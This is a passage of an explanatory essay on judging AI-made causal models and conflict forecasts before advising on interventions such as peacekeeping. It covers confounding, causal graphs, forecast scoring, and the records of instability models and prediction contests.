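# How far to trust AI-made causal models of societies when advising on interventions

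## What advising from a causal model requires

A causal model of a society describes which factors in it change which others, in what direction and, where someone has put numbers on it, by how much. Social scientists have long built such models by hand. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text and underlie current AI advisers, can now write one for a country or a conflict on request, add a forecast and recommend a course of action. Suppose a civil war has ended, and a foreign ministry asks an AI system whether sending peacekeepers to the country will prevent a return to war. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor, in this case the presence of peacekeepers. The ministry would like a yes or a no, but it needs an estimate of how much the intervention would change the risk of another war. An AI system can give a confident answer without having any such estimate.

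Governments already consult machine-made forecasts of conflict. *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2022) examined eleven early-warning systems run by governments, international organisations and NGOs. One public system, VIEWS, is run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It issues monthly predictions of deaths in armed conflict up to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page. The team's annual report to a funder, *VIEWS-PIN* (PRIO, 2026), lists the British, German and Canadian governments as users and counts more than 5,500 downloads from a UN data platform during 2025. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is also working with the team on a scheme, not yet launched, to release money before a food crisis, with conflict forecasts as one input. How ministries use the forecasts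 is mostly unknown, because political sensitivities mean that the team rarely hears. AI advice that includes a recommendation is less well documented. Geneva Peace Week 2025, as documented by the Geneva Peacebuilding Platform, included an introduction to the "Peace Navigator", an AI decision tool for fragile countries. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)*, from a 2026 conference on data and peace, includes a session on where practitioners should use AI and where they should limit or avoid it.

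### Explaining, forecasting and intervening

The ministry's question involves three tasks. The first is to explain why wars come back, for example because a stalemate leaves both armies intact or because diamonds pay for new recruits. The second is to forecast how likely this war is to return if policy stays as it is. The third is to advise on an intervention, which means estimating a treatment effect, the difference in outcome with and without peacekeepers.

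Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) give a medical example in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. An algorithm may predict very well which patients with heart failure will die within five years, and an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor, but nobody concludes that hospitals should turn patients away. Similarly, the presence of UN troops may be a reliable sign that a country is in danger, yet withdrawing them may be a terrible idea.

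Measuring an effect is also different from explaining it. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, measures an effect without explaining how it comes about, which is why Hernán and colleagues think "explanation" is a somewhat misleading name for causal inference. With an AI adviser, the opposite problem is probably the greater concern. It may give a persuasive account of why wars recur, with every mechanism described, but no information on how much 5,000 troops would change the odds of another war.

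Nor is a good forecasting record strong evidence that a model has its causes right. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, works from a standard result that splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the prediction error that would remain even if the model were correct and perfectly estimated. Bias is the error from getting the model's form wrong, and estimation variance is the error from estimating its parameters from a limited sample of cases. Researchers who want to know the causes try to reduce bias. Forecasters will accept some bias if it lowers variance by more, so they may leave out a real cause because the data contain too few wars to estimate its effect. A wrong model can therefore predict better than the correct one, which matters for civil wars because they are rare.

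The exception is a system whose rules are known, because a model that can predict its behavior can also predict the effects of intervening. Some of AI's most famous successes have been in such systems. A Go program has the rules and the full state of the board, and it can run as many experiments as needed by playing more games. Hernán and colleagues contrast this with systems whose laws are only partly known and in which even one experiment may be impossible. A country after a civil war is clearly of the second kind, since nobody can rerun its history without the peacekeepers to see what difference they made.

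AI adds the danger of target substitution, the term *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) uses for a fluent answer to an easier question than the one the user asked. For example, a user asks whether a treatment reduces mortality, and the system fits a predictive model and reports the treatment's coefficient. Or a user asks who should get the treatment, and the system names the people at highest risk. Risk differs from benefit, since a country where war will return whatever anyone does has the highest risk but nothing to gain from a mission. The system answers the easier question in the same confident style as it would the one asked, so the ministry can't tell from the wording that the question has changed.

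### How the totals can point the wrong way

Suppose the AI system has records of 200 countries after civil wars. In 100 of them, peace was hard to keep because the war had ended in a stalemate with both sides still armed. In the other 100, it was easy to keep. Peacekeepers went to 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones. War then returned as follows.

| | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers |
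|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Easy cases | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All cases | 34 of 100 (34%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Among both hard and easy cases, war returned less often in countries with peacekeepers than in those without. When the cases are combined, however, war returned more often in countries with peacekeepers. This reversal arises entirely because the missions went mostly to hard cases, which made up four-fifths of the countries with peacekeepers and one-fifth of those without.

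This is confounding, in which a third factor, here difficulty, influences both the intervention and the outcome, so their correlation misstates the intervention's effect. A complete reversal like this one is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which also occurs in epidemiology and in studies of discrimination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* entry. The numbers in the table are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) found that fighting resumed after about 42% of civil wars without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them. The rates were close partly because missions went where peace was harder to keep.

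To remove the confounding, an analyst compares hard cases with hard cases and easy cases with easy ones, then weights each group by its share of all cases. If peacekeepers went everywhere, war would return in 25% of cases (half of 40% plus half of 10%). If they went nowhere, it would return in 40% (half of 60% plus half of 20%). The average treatment effect is a fall of 15 percentage points. The average differs for subsets of the countries. Without peacekeepers, the 100 countries that received them would have had 52 wars (48 in hard cases and 4 in easy ones) instead of 34, so the effect there is 18 points. For the 100 countries that went without, the effect would have been 12 points. The ministry is asking about one particular country, so it needs the estimate for that type of case, which is 20 points for a hard case and 10 for an easy one.

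All this arithmetic depends on the assumption that, within the hard group and within the easy group, the countries that got peacekeepers were otherwise at the same risk as those that did not. If the UN also considered something the table leaves out, such as whether the generals wanted peace, the adjusted figures are wrong too, and no one could tell from the data.

The 34% and 28% are accurate forecasts, which makes the example awkward for anyone who judges an adviser by its forecasts. A forecaster who knows only whether peacekeepers are present should give exactly those probabilities. But a ministry that took them as advice and kept its troops at home would have had 18 more wars.

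A correct estimate of an intervention's effect is not enough to decide whether to intervene. In hard cases one mission in five prevents a war, and in easy cases one in ten. Whether either is worth the money and the soldiers' lives depends on costs and values that are not in the table. For this reason, Sosa and Betancourt treat decision as a separate task from both prediction and causal inference.

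### Why several causal graphs fit the same data

The adjustment relied on a causal graph, which is a causal model drawn with factors as nodes and direct effects as arrows. One arrow ran from difficulty to peacekeepers, because missions go to hard cases. Another ran from difficulty to renewed war, and a third from peacekeepers to renewed war.

The same 200 cases support the opposite advice if the first arrow runs the other way, from peacekeepers to difficulty. This would be so if "hard" meant that several armed factions were still holding out a year after the ceasefire, and missions caused this, perhaps because small factions saw a chance of a seat at internationally brokered talks. In this story, half the countries receive a mission, 80% of those become hard cases compared with 20% of the rest, and war returns at the same four rates as before. This reproduces every cell of the table. But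 difficulty is now one of the ways missions affect the risk of war, and an analyst who compares hard cases only with hard cases leaves that effect out. The right comparison is therefore between the totals, and peacekeepers raise the risk of war by 6 points.

Epidemiologists have made this mistake with real data. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, which a careless reader might take to mean that smoking protects them. Hernán and colleagues explain that smoking itself lowers birthweight, so adjusting for birthweight introduces bias. An algorithm that relies only on associations might still adjust for birthweight, because it is strongly associated with both smoking and infant death.

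*Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (2009) gives the general rule. Two graphs without loops imply the same pattern of statistical independence exactly when they join the same pairs of factors and have the same "unshielded colliders". An unshielded collider is a place where arrows from two factors meet at a third and no arrow joins the first two. In the peacekeeping example, all three pairs are joined, so there are no unshielded colliders and all six possible loop-free graphs fit equally well. Knowing that the return to war came last rules out four of them, leaving the two stories above.

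Even when a causal model has few arrows, data may not settle which way they point. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives the standard example of three factors in a row. Applied to conflict, a weak state might cause poverty, which causes war; poverty might cause both the weak state and the war; or war might cause poverty, which weakens the state. In all three cases, the strength of the state is related to war overall but unrelated to it among equally poor countries, so no test of independence can tell them apart. Yet a programme to strengthen the state would prevent war only in the first case. Data can sometimes settle the directions. If weak states and wars each cause poverty independently, they will be unrelated overall but related among equally poor countries, which none of the other three graphs produces.

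Learning even that much from data requires assuming that no unmeasured factor influences two of the measured ones, and that no two effects happen to cancel. If missions deter attacks and also provoke them in equal measure, the data will show no connection, and a method that infers the graph from which variables are independent will wrongly leave the arrows out. Averin and colleagues add that the statistical tests must give correct results, which they consider arguably the most fragile assumption in practice. Many factors that matter in a society, such as trust, also cannot be measured directly, so analysts infer them from surveys and other indicators. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) notes that the same ambiguity arises there, because in linear models with normally distributed variables, equivalent graphs fit the indicators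 equally well.

A more capable AI system could not get round this from the same data alone. Sosa and Betancourt prove that if two possible worlds generate data with exactly the same probabilities but differ in the answer to the question, any method of estimation behaves identically in both, so it cannot converge on the right answer in each. More records of the same kind or more computing would not help.

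Dropping all the assumptions shows how much the estimate depends on them. Nobody observed how the 100 countries with peacekeepers would have fared without them, or how the other 100 would have fared with them, so the number of wars in each case could have been anything from 0 to 100. Sending missions everywhere would then give a war rate between 17% and 67%, and sending none would give a rate between 14% and 64%. The effect of the missions could be anything from a 47-percentage-point decrease in the war rate to a 53-point increase. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or outside evidence.

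An LLM can bring in such outside knowledge. It has learned from a great deal of history and social science, so it has some of the causal knowledge that algorithms were traditionally assumed to lack, and it drafts causal graphs from that as well as from data. This knowledge may well include the fact that stalemates come before missions. Sosa and Betancourt accept that AI systems may come to contribute to every part of such an analysis. But the advice then depends on the system's outside knowledge, and a good fit to the dataset is no evidence that this knowledge is correct.

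### Scores for forecasts of rare events

Forecasts have a great advantage over causal estimates as evidence because they can be checked against what happens, such as whether war returns. No comparable check exists for the effect of peacekeepers, since the ministry will never see the same country both with and without them. Even forecasts become harder to check once people respond to them. Lindqvist-McGowan, von der Maase and Timlick (2025) point out that, without good records of peace operations, an analyst cannot tell a wrong forecast from an intervention that worked. Still, most of the hard evidence on models of conflict consists of forecast scores, which are easy to misread when the event is rare.

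A hypothetical system monitors 1,000 country-years, each covering one country for one year. In 20 of them, a new conflict starts. This is called an onset, as distinct from the continuation of an old conflict. The base rate, the share of country-years with an onset, is 2%. The system raises an alarm in 80% of the country-years with an onset and in 10% of those without.

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
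|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four scores follow directly from the counts.

| Score | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, or recall | hits ÷ all onsets | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | false alarms ÷ all years without onset | 98 ÷ 980 = 10% |
| Precision | hits ÷ all alarms | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |
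| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.24 |

Only 14% of the system's alarms are right, even though it catches 80% of onsets, because the 10% error rate applies to 980 quiet years and the 80% success rate to only 20 violent ones. That may be acceptable if each alarm prompts a diplomat's visit, but if each one sends a peacekeeping force, 98 forces go to places where no conflict was about to start. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Plain accuracy, the share of all years the system gets right, is close to useless here because the system scores 89.8%, while a simple rule that never predicts an onset scores 98%. A model has to beat a simple rule like this, called a baseline, before anyone credits it with skill.

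Most systems produce a probability or a risk score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more onsets but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks onset years above quiet ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen onset year has a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet year, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the single threshold in the table, AUC is high, at 0.85, but precision is only 14%, because AUC ignores the base rate. If there were 200 onsets in 1,000 country-years, the same system's AUC would still be 0.85, but its precision would rise to 67%.

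A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen. Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to tell more likely cases from less likely ones. If an event occurs in 2% of country-years, a forecaster who gives every country a 2% probability every year is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which countries are at higher risk.

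The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and analysts can break it down into parts for each. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting an onset as 1 and a quiet year as 0, so lower is better. Always forecasting 2%, the base rate, scores 0.0196. If the system treats each alarm as certain war and each absence of an alarm as certain peace, it is completely wrong 102 times in 1,000 and scores 0.102, about five times worse than the base-rate forecast. If it instead gives a 14% probability for the same alarms and 0.5% otherwise, based on the table, it scores 0.0177, about a tenth better than the base-rate forecast. The forecasts of certain war or peace are an extreme case of overconfidence, which means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for the accuracy achieved.

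## Forecasts of war and instability checked against what happened

The best-known model of political crisis performs much like the hypothetical alarm system above, but raises false alarms about twice as often. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics, built it to identify countries that would go into crisis two years later. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported an accuracy of over 80%. That figure is correct but easy to misread, and the model did worse in later years.

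### Four variables and two years' warning

The model forecasts the start of a civil war (at least 1,000 deaths in total and 100 a year), a collapse of central authority, a sharp turn away from democracy, or a campaign of mass killing by a state. It uses only four facts about a country: its regime type, infant mortality, whether four or more of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority. Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need many more variables and a different model for each kind of crisis. They tried others, including income, inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports, but none was statistically significant once the four were in the model. Neural networks did not predict much better.

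Regime type mattered most. The most dangerous type was a "partial democracy with factionalism", where elections are competitive but polarised blocs treat them as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The odds of a crisis in such a country were about 37 times those in a full autocracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from 13.5 to 101, so the odds were clearly higher, but by an uncertain amount.

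Crises are rare, so the team borrowed a design that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. For each country that went into crisis, it drew three stable countries at random from the same region and year. For example, if a crisis began in an African country in 1969, the three controls were African countries that had been stable from 1965 to 1971, and the model used 1967 data for all four. This gave 117 crisis onsets and 351 controls. The team set the alarm threshold so that the model misclassified about the same percentage of onsets as of controls.

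The team then ran a more realistic test of how an analyst who had the model in 1994 would have done over the next ten years. For each year from 1995 to 2004, it estimated the model's coefficients from earlier data, ranked all eligible countries by risk, and counted the top fifth as alarms. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published counts, except the 87%, which Goldstone and colleagues report directly.

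| | Matched sample | All countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets among all cases | 117 of 468 (25%) | 21 of 1,246 (1.7%) |
| Onsets with an alarm | 80% | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Stable cases without an alarm | 82% | 81% (992 of 1,225) |
| Alarms that were right | 59% | 7% (18 of 251) |
| Onsets among the riskiest tenth | 87% | about 11% (14 of about 125) |

In the first comparison, the model separated onsets from stable cases as well in the whole world as in the sample. But onsets are much rarer in the whole world, so only 7% of its alarms were right. A ministry using the model would have had a watch list of about 25 countries a year, and about two of them would have had a crisis when predicted. The model still showed skill, since a country on the list was about 24 times as likely to have an onset as one off it.

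Policymakers could easily have got too favourable an impression of these forecasts. In *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, a report for the United States Institute of Peace, Goldstone (2008) told them that roughly 90% of countries in the top tenth of risk scores had a crisis within two years. That figure comes from a matched sample in which a quarter of the cases were crisis onsets by design. In the test on all countries, the equivalent was about 11%. The report explains that it calculates "accuracy" as the average of the success rates for crises and for stable countries, but that measure, like AUC, ignores the base rate.

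Some of the false alarms were probably early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an onset of instability within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. These estimates also draw on the matched samples and may be too high. In other cases, somebody may have prevented the crisis.

### The test decade was the model's best decade

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the Task Force model on other periods. Its predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it. It performed relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011 broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe, but they do not fully explain the decline.

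Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change. They may well be right, but the peak in exactly that window has another possible explanation. The imaginary analyst of 1994 used coefficients estimated from earlier data, but the model's developers chose its four variables and its regime categories by searching through data up to 2003. That data already included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. The model caught three of the four new onsets, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to settle the matter.

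Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage. Information about the test cases gets into the model while it is being built, which makes the test easier than a real forecast. The crudest form is testing a model on its own training data. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) found that many earlier models of instability had been tested this way or not at all. A less obvious form comes from missing data. Poor and war-torn countries often publish no statistics, so analysts use a program to fill the gaps. If the program uses the whole dataset, including the test years and their outcomes, the filled-in numbers can contain information about where war broke out.

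In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan re-analysed papers in which complex machine-learning models seemed to predict civil war far better than logistic regression, the older method that the Task Force used. All of these papers had leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

Baillie and colleagues tested their model on years kept separate from the data used to fit it. The model has three inputs (regime type, infant mortality and years since the last crisis), and they scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all possible alarm thresholds. Its forecasts one year ahead scored 0.108. Crises began in 2.0% of country-years, so a random ranking would score about 0.02. The model is therefore roughly five times better than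 chance, but far below the maximum of 1. This seems a less misleading summary of the state of the art for models of this type than "80% accuracy". They also point out that the original Task Force model can't be used today because nobody has updated its data on discrimination since 2009.

The decline matters for advice because Goldstone and colleagues drew a policy lesson from the model. They argued that governments can't do much about mountains or population size but can sometimes reform institutions, and that reformers should try to discourage factionalism. This treats the strongest predictor as something like a cause. The political scientist James Vreeland had objected that the coding of factionalism takes account of low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, so the model was partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding direct measures of protest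 and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type hardly changed.

That is a good answer to Vreeland, but it does not establish what a reform would achieve. Elites may split into hostile factions because they already see the state failing, and if so, a programme to reduce factionalism would do little. And if the link between regime type and crisis was weaker after 2004, a reform today might not have the effect it would have had in the 1990s, even if the link was causal then. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against treating success or failure at prediction as evidence about causes.

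### Forecasts to 2050, scored after nine years

This kind of leakage is impossible when the test years have not happened yet. In 2011, researchers at PRIO published a probability of armed conflict for every country and year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) used data from 1970 to 2009 to estimate how likely a country is to move between peace, minor conflict and major conflict (over 1,000 deaths a year) from one year to the next. The inputs were population, infant mortality, age structure, education, dependence on oil, ethnic divisions, and the recent history of conflict in the country and its neighbours.

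The team forecast 40 years ahead by simulating the world one year at a time, using population and education projections from the UN and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. A simulated war in one country raised the risk of war there and in neighboring countries the following year. A country's probability of being at war in a given year, such as 2018, was the share of simulations in which it was at war that year.

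The team first checked the method by estimating the model on data up to 2000 and forecasting 2007–2009, which gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.937. After nine years, two of the original authors and a colleague scored the published forecasts.

| Years forecast | Alarm threshold | Conflicts caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 (original check) | 30% | 79% | 8.5% |
| 2010–2018 (published forecasts) | 30% | nearly 70% | 3.5% |
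| 2010–2018 (published forecasts) | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

The figures for 2010–2018 come from *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021), a summary for the general public. At the 30% threshold, the model correctly predicted fewer conflicts than in the original check but also raised fewer false alarms, so the change wasn't simply a decline in skill.

These scores look much better than the Task Force's, mainly because the question is easier. The PRIO model forecasts whether a country will have a conflict in a given year, including one already under way, and about 15% of countries had one in 2009. At that base rate, the error rates from the original check imply that about 62% of alarms would be right. A model could score well on this question mostly by predicting that countries at war will stay at war, so the area under the curve alone does not show how much the PRIO model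 improved on a rule that predicts no change.

In the full evaluation, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (2021), Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk judge the forecasts "meaningful and reasonably accurate", but worse for minor conflicts than for major ones, and wrong about some important regional shifts. One serious error concerned western Asia and North Africa, where the 2013 paper had forecast a particularly strong decline in conflict. The model, which had no variable for political upheaval, missed the wars of 2011 in Libya and Syria. It correctly forecast a conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the one in Sri Lanka, and it identified most of the minor conflicts that later escalated. Nygård and colleagues say that it often got the country right but the date wrong.

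Bowlsby and colleagues are less positive, and report problems for this model similar to those of the Task Force's model. Both verdicts can be right, since a model may get worse and still be reasonably accurate, but the more favourable one comes from the forecasters themselves.

A forecast for one country is much harder to judge than the whole set of forecasts. The model put the probability of civil war in the United States at around 10% in each year from 2010. If the years were independent, a country with that risk would have a 39% chance of avoiding war for all nine years from 2010 to 2018. Peace in those years is therefore weak evidence that 10% was too high. A ministry asking about one country has the same problem, so it has to rely on how the model did elsewhere.

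### Significant causes that forecast very little

Much of what social scientists believe about the causes of civil war comes from studies that report which factors are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong an association. With enough data, even a weak association is significant. For example, if war starts in 3% of 4,000 country-years in oil exporters and 1.5% of 4,000 in other countries, there are 120 onsets against 60. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries. But an analyst who predicted war in every exporter every year would be wrong 97% of the time and would miss a third of the wars. The area under the ROC curve would be 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

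In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the statistical significance of each variable with its predictive power in two of the most influential models of civil war. They found that significance could be a very misleading guide to predictive power. Decades of studies had produced many significant results but "little accurate guidance" on where conflict would start.

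A later test put numbers on the failure. In a 2012 draft, Ward, Metternich and colleagues, in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, took a famous civil-war model by James Fearon and David Laitin, which uses data up to 1999, and applied it to the years 2000–2009. There were 33 onsets. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the model caught two of them and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, it caught 15 and raised 256 false alarms, so about 5% of alarms were right. (The draft's text gives slightly different counts, 18 and 244.)

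This test is somewhat unfair to the model. It compares cumulative probabilities, which rise every year a country stays at peace, with whether war broke out in that particular year. That guarantees a growing number of false alarms. The draft says the model vastly over-predicts, with 81 expected onsets against 33 actual ones, but in 2000, before the probabilities had accumulated, the model predicted two onsets and three occurred. But it ranked countries badly that year, and its area under the curve for the whole decade was only 0.65. The draft acknowledges that Fearon and Laitin had not offered the model as a forecasting tool.

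A factor can be a real cause and still be useless for forecasting. Mountains may help rebels hide, but they don't change from year to year, so they can't explain why a war starts in a particular year. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* reports that changes in commodity prices, which are central to economists' work on the causes of conflict, add little to forecasts of outbreaks. The failed forecasts are therefore weak evidence that poverty or oil has no effect. They more strongly suggest that the effects are small compared with the other things that determine whether a war starts.

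For the same reason, a causal graph that an AI adviser drafts from the published literature could have dozens of statistically significant results supporting each arrow and still do very little to help the ministry predict what will happen.

Researchers differ on how much a successful forecast supports a causal theory. Ward, Metternich and their co-authors want prediction to be a "gold standard" for theories of conflict, because it stops researchers from choosing whichever explanation fits after the event. Nygård and colleagues say, more modestly, that a successful forecast justifies a little more confidence in the theory behind it. Their view seems about right, because different causal models can give identical forecasts, as the two stories about peacekeepers did.

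### Two theories with public forecasts

Most of the models above are statistical summaries with some theory in the choice of variables. Peter Turchin, who studies cycles in the history of societies, started from a causal theory. In 2010 he forecast that political instability would rise in the United States and Europe, with a peak in the US around 2020. The theory came from Jack Goldstone, the same scholar who led the paper on the Task Force model, and his earlier work on the English Civil War and the French Revolution. It combines three pressures:

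political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × fiscal distress of the state

The theory calculates stress by multiplying three factors. The first rises when wages stagnate, the second when there are more ambitious graduates than positions for them, and the third when public debt grows and trust in the state falls. Stress therefore stays low if any one factor is close to zero.

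Peter Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast themselves in 2020. Elyse DeFranco writes in a news report on their check that peaceful protests and violent riots had both increased in the US since 2010, with similar trends in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Their data ended before the pandemic and the 2020 protests against police brutality. Other researchers objected that the model leaves out issues that often drive American unrest, such as race relations, abortion and gun control. Turchin and Korotayev argued that the events of 2020 had worsened the underlying pressures, including economic hardship and distrust of the state.

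Turchin deserves credit for publicly forecasting the right direction ten years in advance. But this is a single forecast with no probability attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it or check its calibration. A forecaster with no theory would have had perhaps an even chance of correctly predicting that unrest would rise. The argument about 2020 also makes the theory harder to test. If a pandemic that was not part of the forecast can count as confirming the theory because it increased hardship, it is not clear what kind of unrest would count against the theory.

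The rise in unrest in the 2010s also fits other theories, so it does not show whether Turchin's is right. Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), agree with Turchin that recent politics in the US and Europe has been destabilising. But they expect the main trouble in coming decades to be fiscal, as the share of people of working age shrinks and governments struggle to pay for pensions and health care. In China, that share is projected to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050. Their model leaves out education, whereas Turchin's treats a surplus of graduates as a main source of instability. A government might therefore worry about expanding its universities if it believed Turchin, but would look at taxes and the retirement age if it believed Zeng and colleagues.

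Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has made many more forecasts. His model treats a political decision as a bargain. Experts on a country list the players and estimate each one's preferred outcome on a scale, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue. Each player's weight is its influence times its concern, and the first estimate of the outcome is the weighted median. For example, if players with weights of 30, 30 and 40 want outcomes of 0, 40 and 100, the estimate is 40, because the running total of weights passes half there. The model then simulates rounds in which players put pressure on each other and change position.

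In 1984, Bueno de Mesquita published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini. They did so when Khomeini died in 1989. The most quoted accuracy figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA officer, who wrote in 1995 that forecasts made with the agency's version of Bueno de Mesquita's model had been right about 90% of the time, and precisely right about twice as often as conventional analysis.

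Outsiders can learn little from the 90% figure. The cases were mostly secret, so there is no public list of hits and misses and no base rate to compare them with. Some political outcomes are easy to forecast, and the experts who supply the inputs may already know the answer. On that last point, Feder replied that the model had often been right when its forecasts differed from those of the analysts who supplied its data. In 2011, Jason Scholz, Gregory Calbert and Glen Smith tried to rebuild the model from its publications and had to work out the unclear parts themselves.

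Of the models here, this one comes closest to what a ministry wants from an AI adviser, because a user can change one player's position and see how the predicted outcome changes. But Feder's score is for forecasts of what would happen, and no comparable score exists for predictions of how the outcome would change if a player took a different position.

### Why accuracy declines

When the causes of instability change, a model's forecasts are still based on the old ones. Autocracies were comparatively stable during the period the Task Force's data covered, but then several had uprisings within months of each other. Even careful analysis of the data from before 2010 would not have revealed that this was coming. A model can be re-estimated as new crises occur, but only two or three begin each year worldwide, so it takes a long time to detect a change.

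The small number of onsets also makes it hard to tell whether accuracy has declined. The Task Force model caught 18 of 21 onsets in its test decade, or 86%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 95%. If it caught 70% in the next decade, the drop could be due to chance. Scores for single years are close to meaningless because they rest on so few onsets. In the test of Fearon and Laitin's model, the area under the curve was 0.35 in 2000, worse than guessing, and 0.85 in 2007, but one of those years had only three onsets and the other had four.

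Another difficulty in forecasting onsets may remain even with better data. Goldstone argues that a crisis needs both an unstable country and a trigger, such as an assassination or a rigged election. Very stable countries survive the trigger and very unstable ones eventually face one, but whether a country in between has a crisis depends on events that nobody can foresee. Even a model that correctly gave a group of countries a 60% risk of crisis could not identify which of them would have one.

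Newer systems have the same weakness. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, about the VIEWS team's first contest, says that models had become much better at predicting that a war or a peace would continue, but still predicted changes poorly. In slides on its own system, the VIEWS team says that the system underpredicts onsets. There is some evidence that news data can improve these forecasts. News can change in the month before a war, while infant mortality, for example, barely changes. The economists Mueller and Rauh extracted topics from 3.8 million newspaper articles and found that the topics helped to forecast "hard" onsets, which are those in countries without a recent history of conflict.

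Finally, wars differ enormously in size, and a forecast that a war will start doesn't predict how many people it will kill. Suppose that wars at least four times as deadly are half as likely. Then among wars that kill at least 1,000 people, one in ten kills more than 100,000, and one in a hundred kills more than 10 million. In a long list of such wars, total deaths are on average only about twice the deaths in the worst one. The average death toll of past wars is a poor predictor of the next war's toll, because it depends mostly on whether the record happens to include a catastrophe.

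Real wars seem to roughly follow this pattern. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted such a curve to interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 and found nearly the same rate of decline for the larger ones. He also estimated that the relative peace among states since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. PRIO noted in September 2026 that researchers have paid little attention to why some wars become so much worse than others.

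If teams built and scored forecasts of deaths using ordinary squared error, a handful of huge wars would determine which model looked best. VIEWS has therefore optimised its model on a logarithmic scale, where predicting 10,000 deaths when 100,000 people die is about as bad as predicting 10 when 100 die. This is statistically sensible, though the team says it is unsure which criterion is best. But for a ministry deciding where to send peacekeepers, the first error is a thousand times worse, because it misses 90,000 deaths rather than 90.

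## Prediction contests between conflict models, AI systems and simple baselines

Most of the scores so far come from researchers who tested their own models on past wars. Each team chose its own years, countries and measure of success, so readers can't compare the results to see whose model is best. Information about the test years can also leak into the models. A prediction contest avoids both problems because all the teams forecast the same thing and submit their forecasts before the events, and the organisers score everyone by the same rules and simple baselines.

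### The first contest: changes in violence

The VIEWS team has run two contests. In the first, 15 teams had until 30 September 2020 to forecast how deaths in armed conflict would change in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, explain that they chose change as the target because existing systems were poor at predicting it. The target for each country was

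change = ln(deaths in the forecast month + 1) − ln(deaths in August 2020 + 1)

August was the last month with data. On this logarithmic scale, a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts the same as a rise from 10 to 120. The contest's independent scoring committee disliked this because it treats the start of a conflict the same as the growth of an old one.

Accounts of how well the models did seem to contradict each other. PRIO concluded in 2022 that models could learn to predict changes in deaths better than a baseline. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reported that, on common measures, most of the models had done worse than a rule that always predicts no change. The accounts differ partly because the organisers also supplied a machine-learning model as a second baseline, and partly because the results depend on the choice of score.

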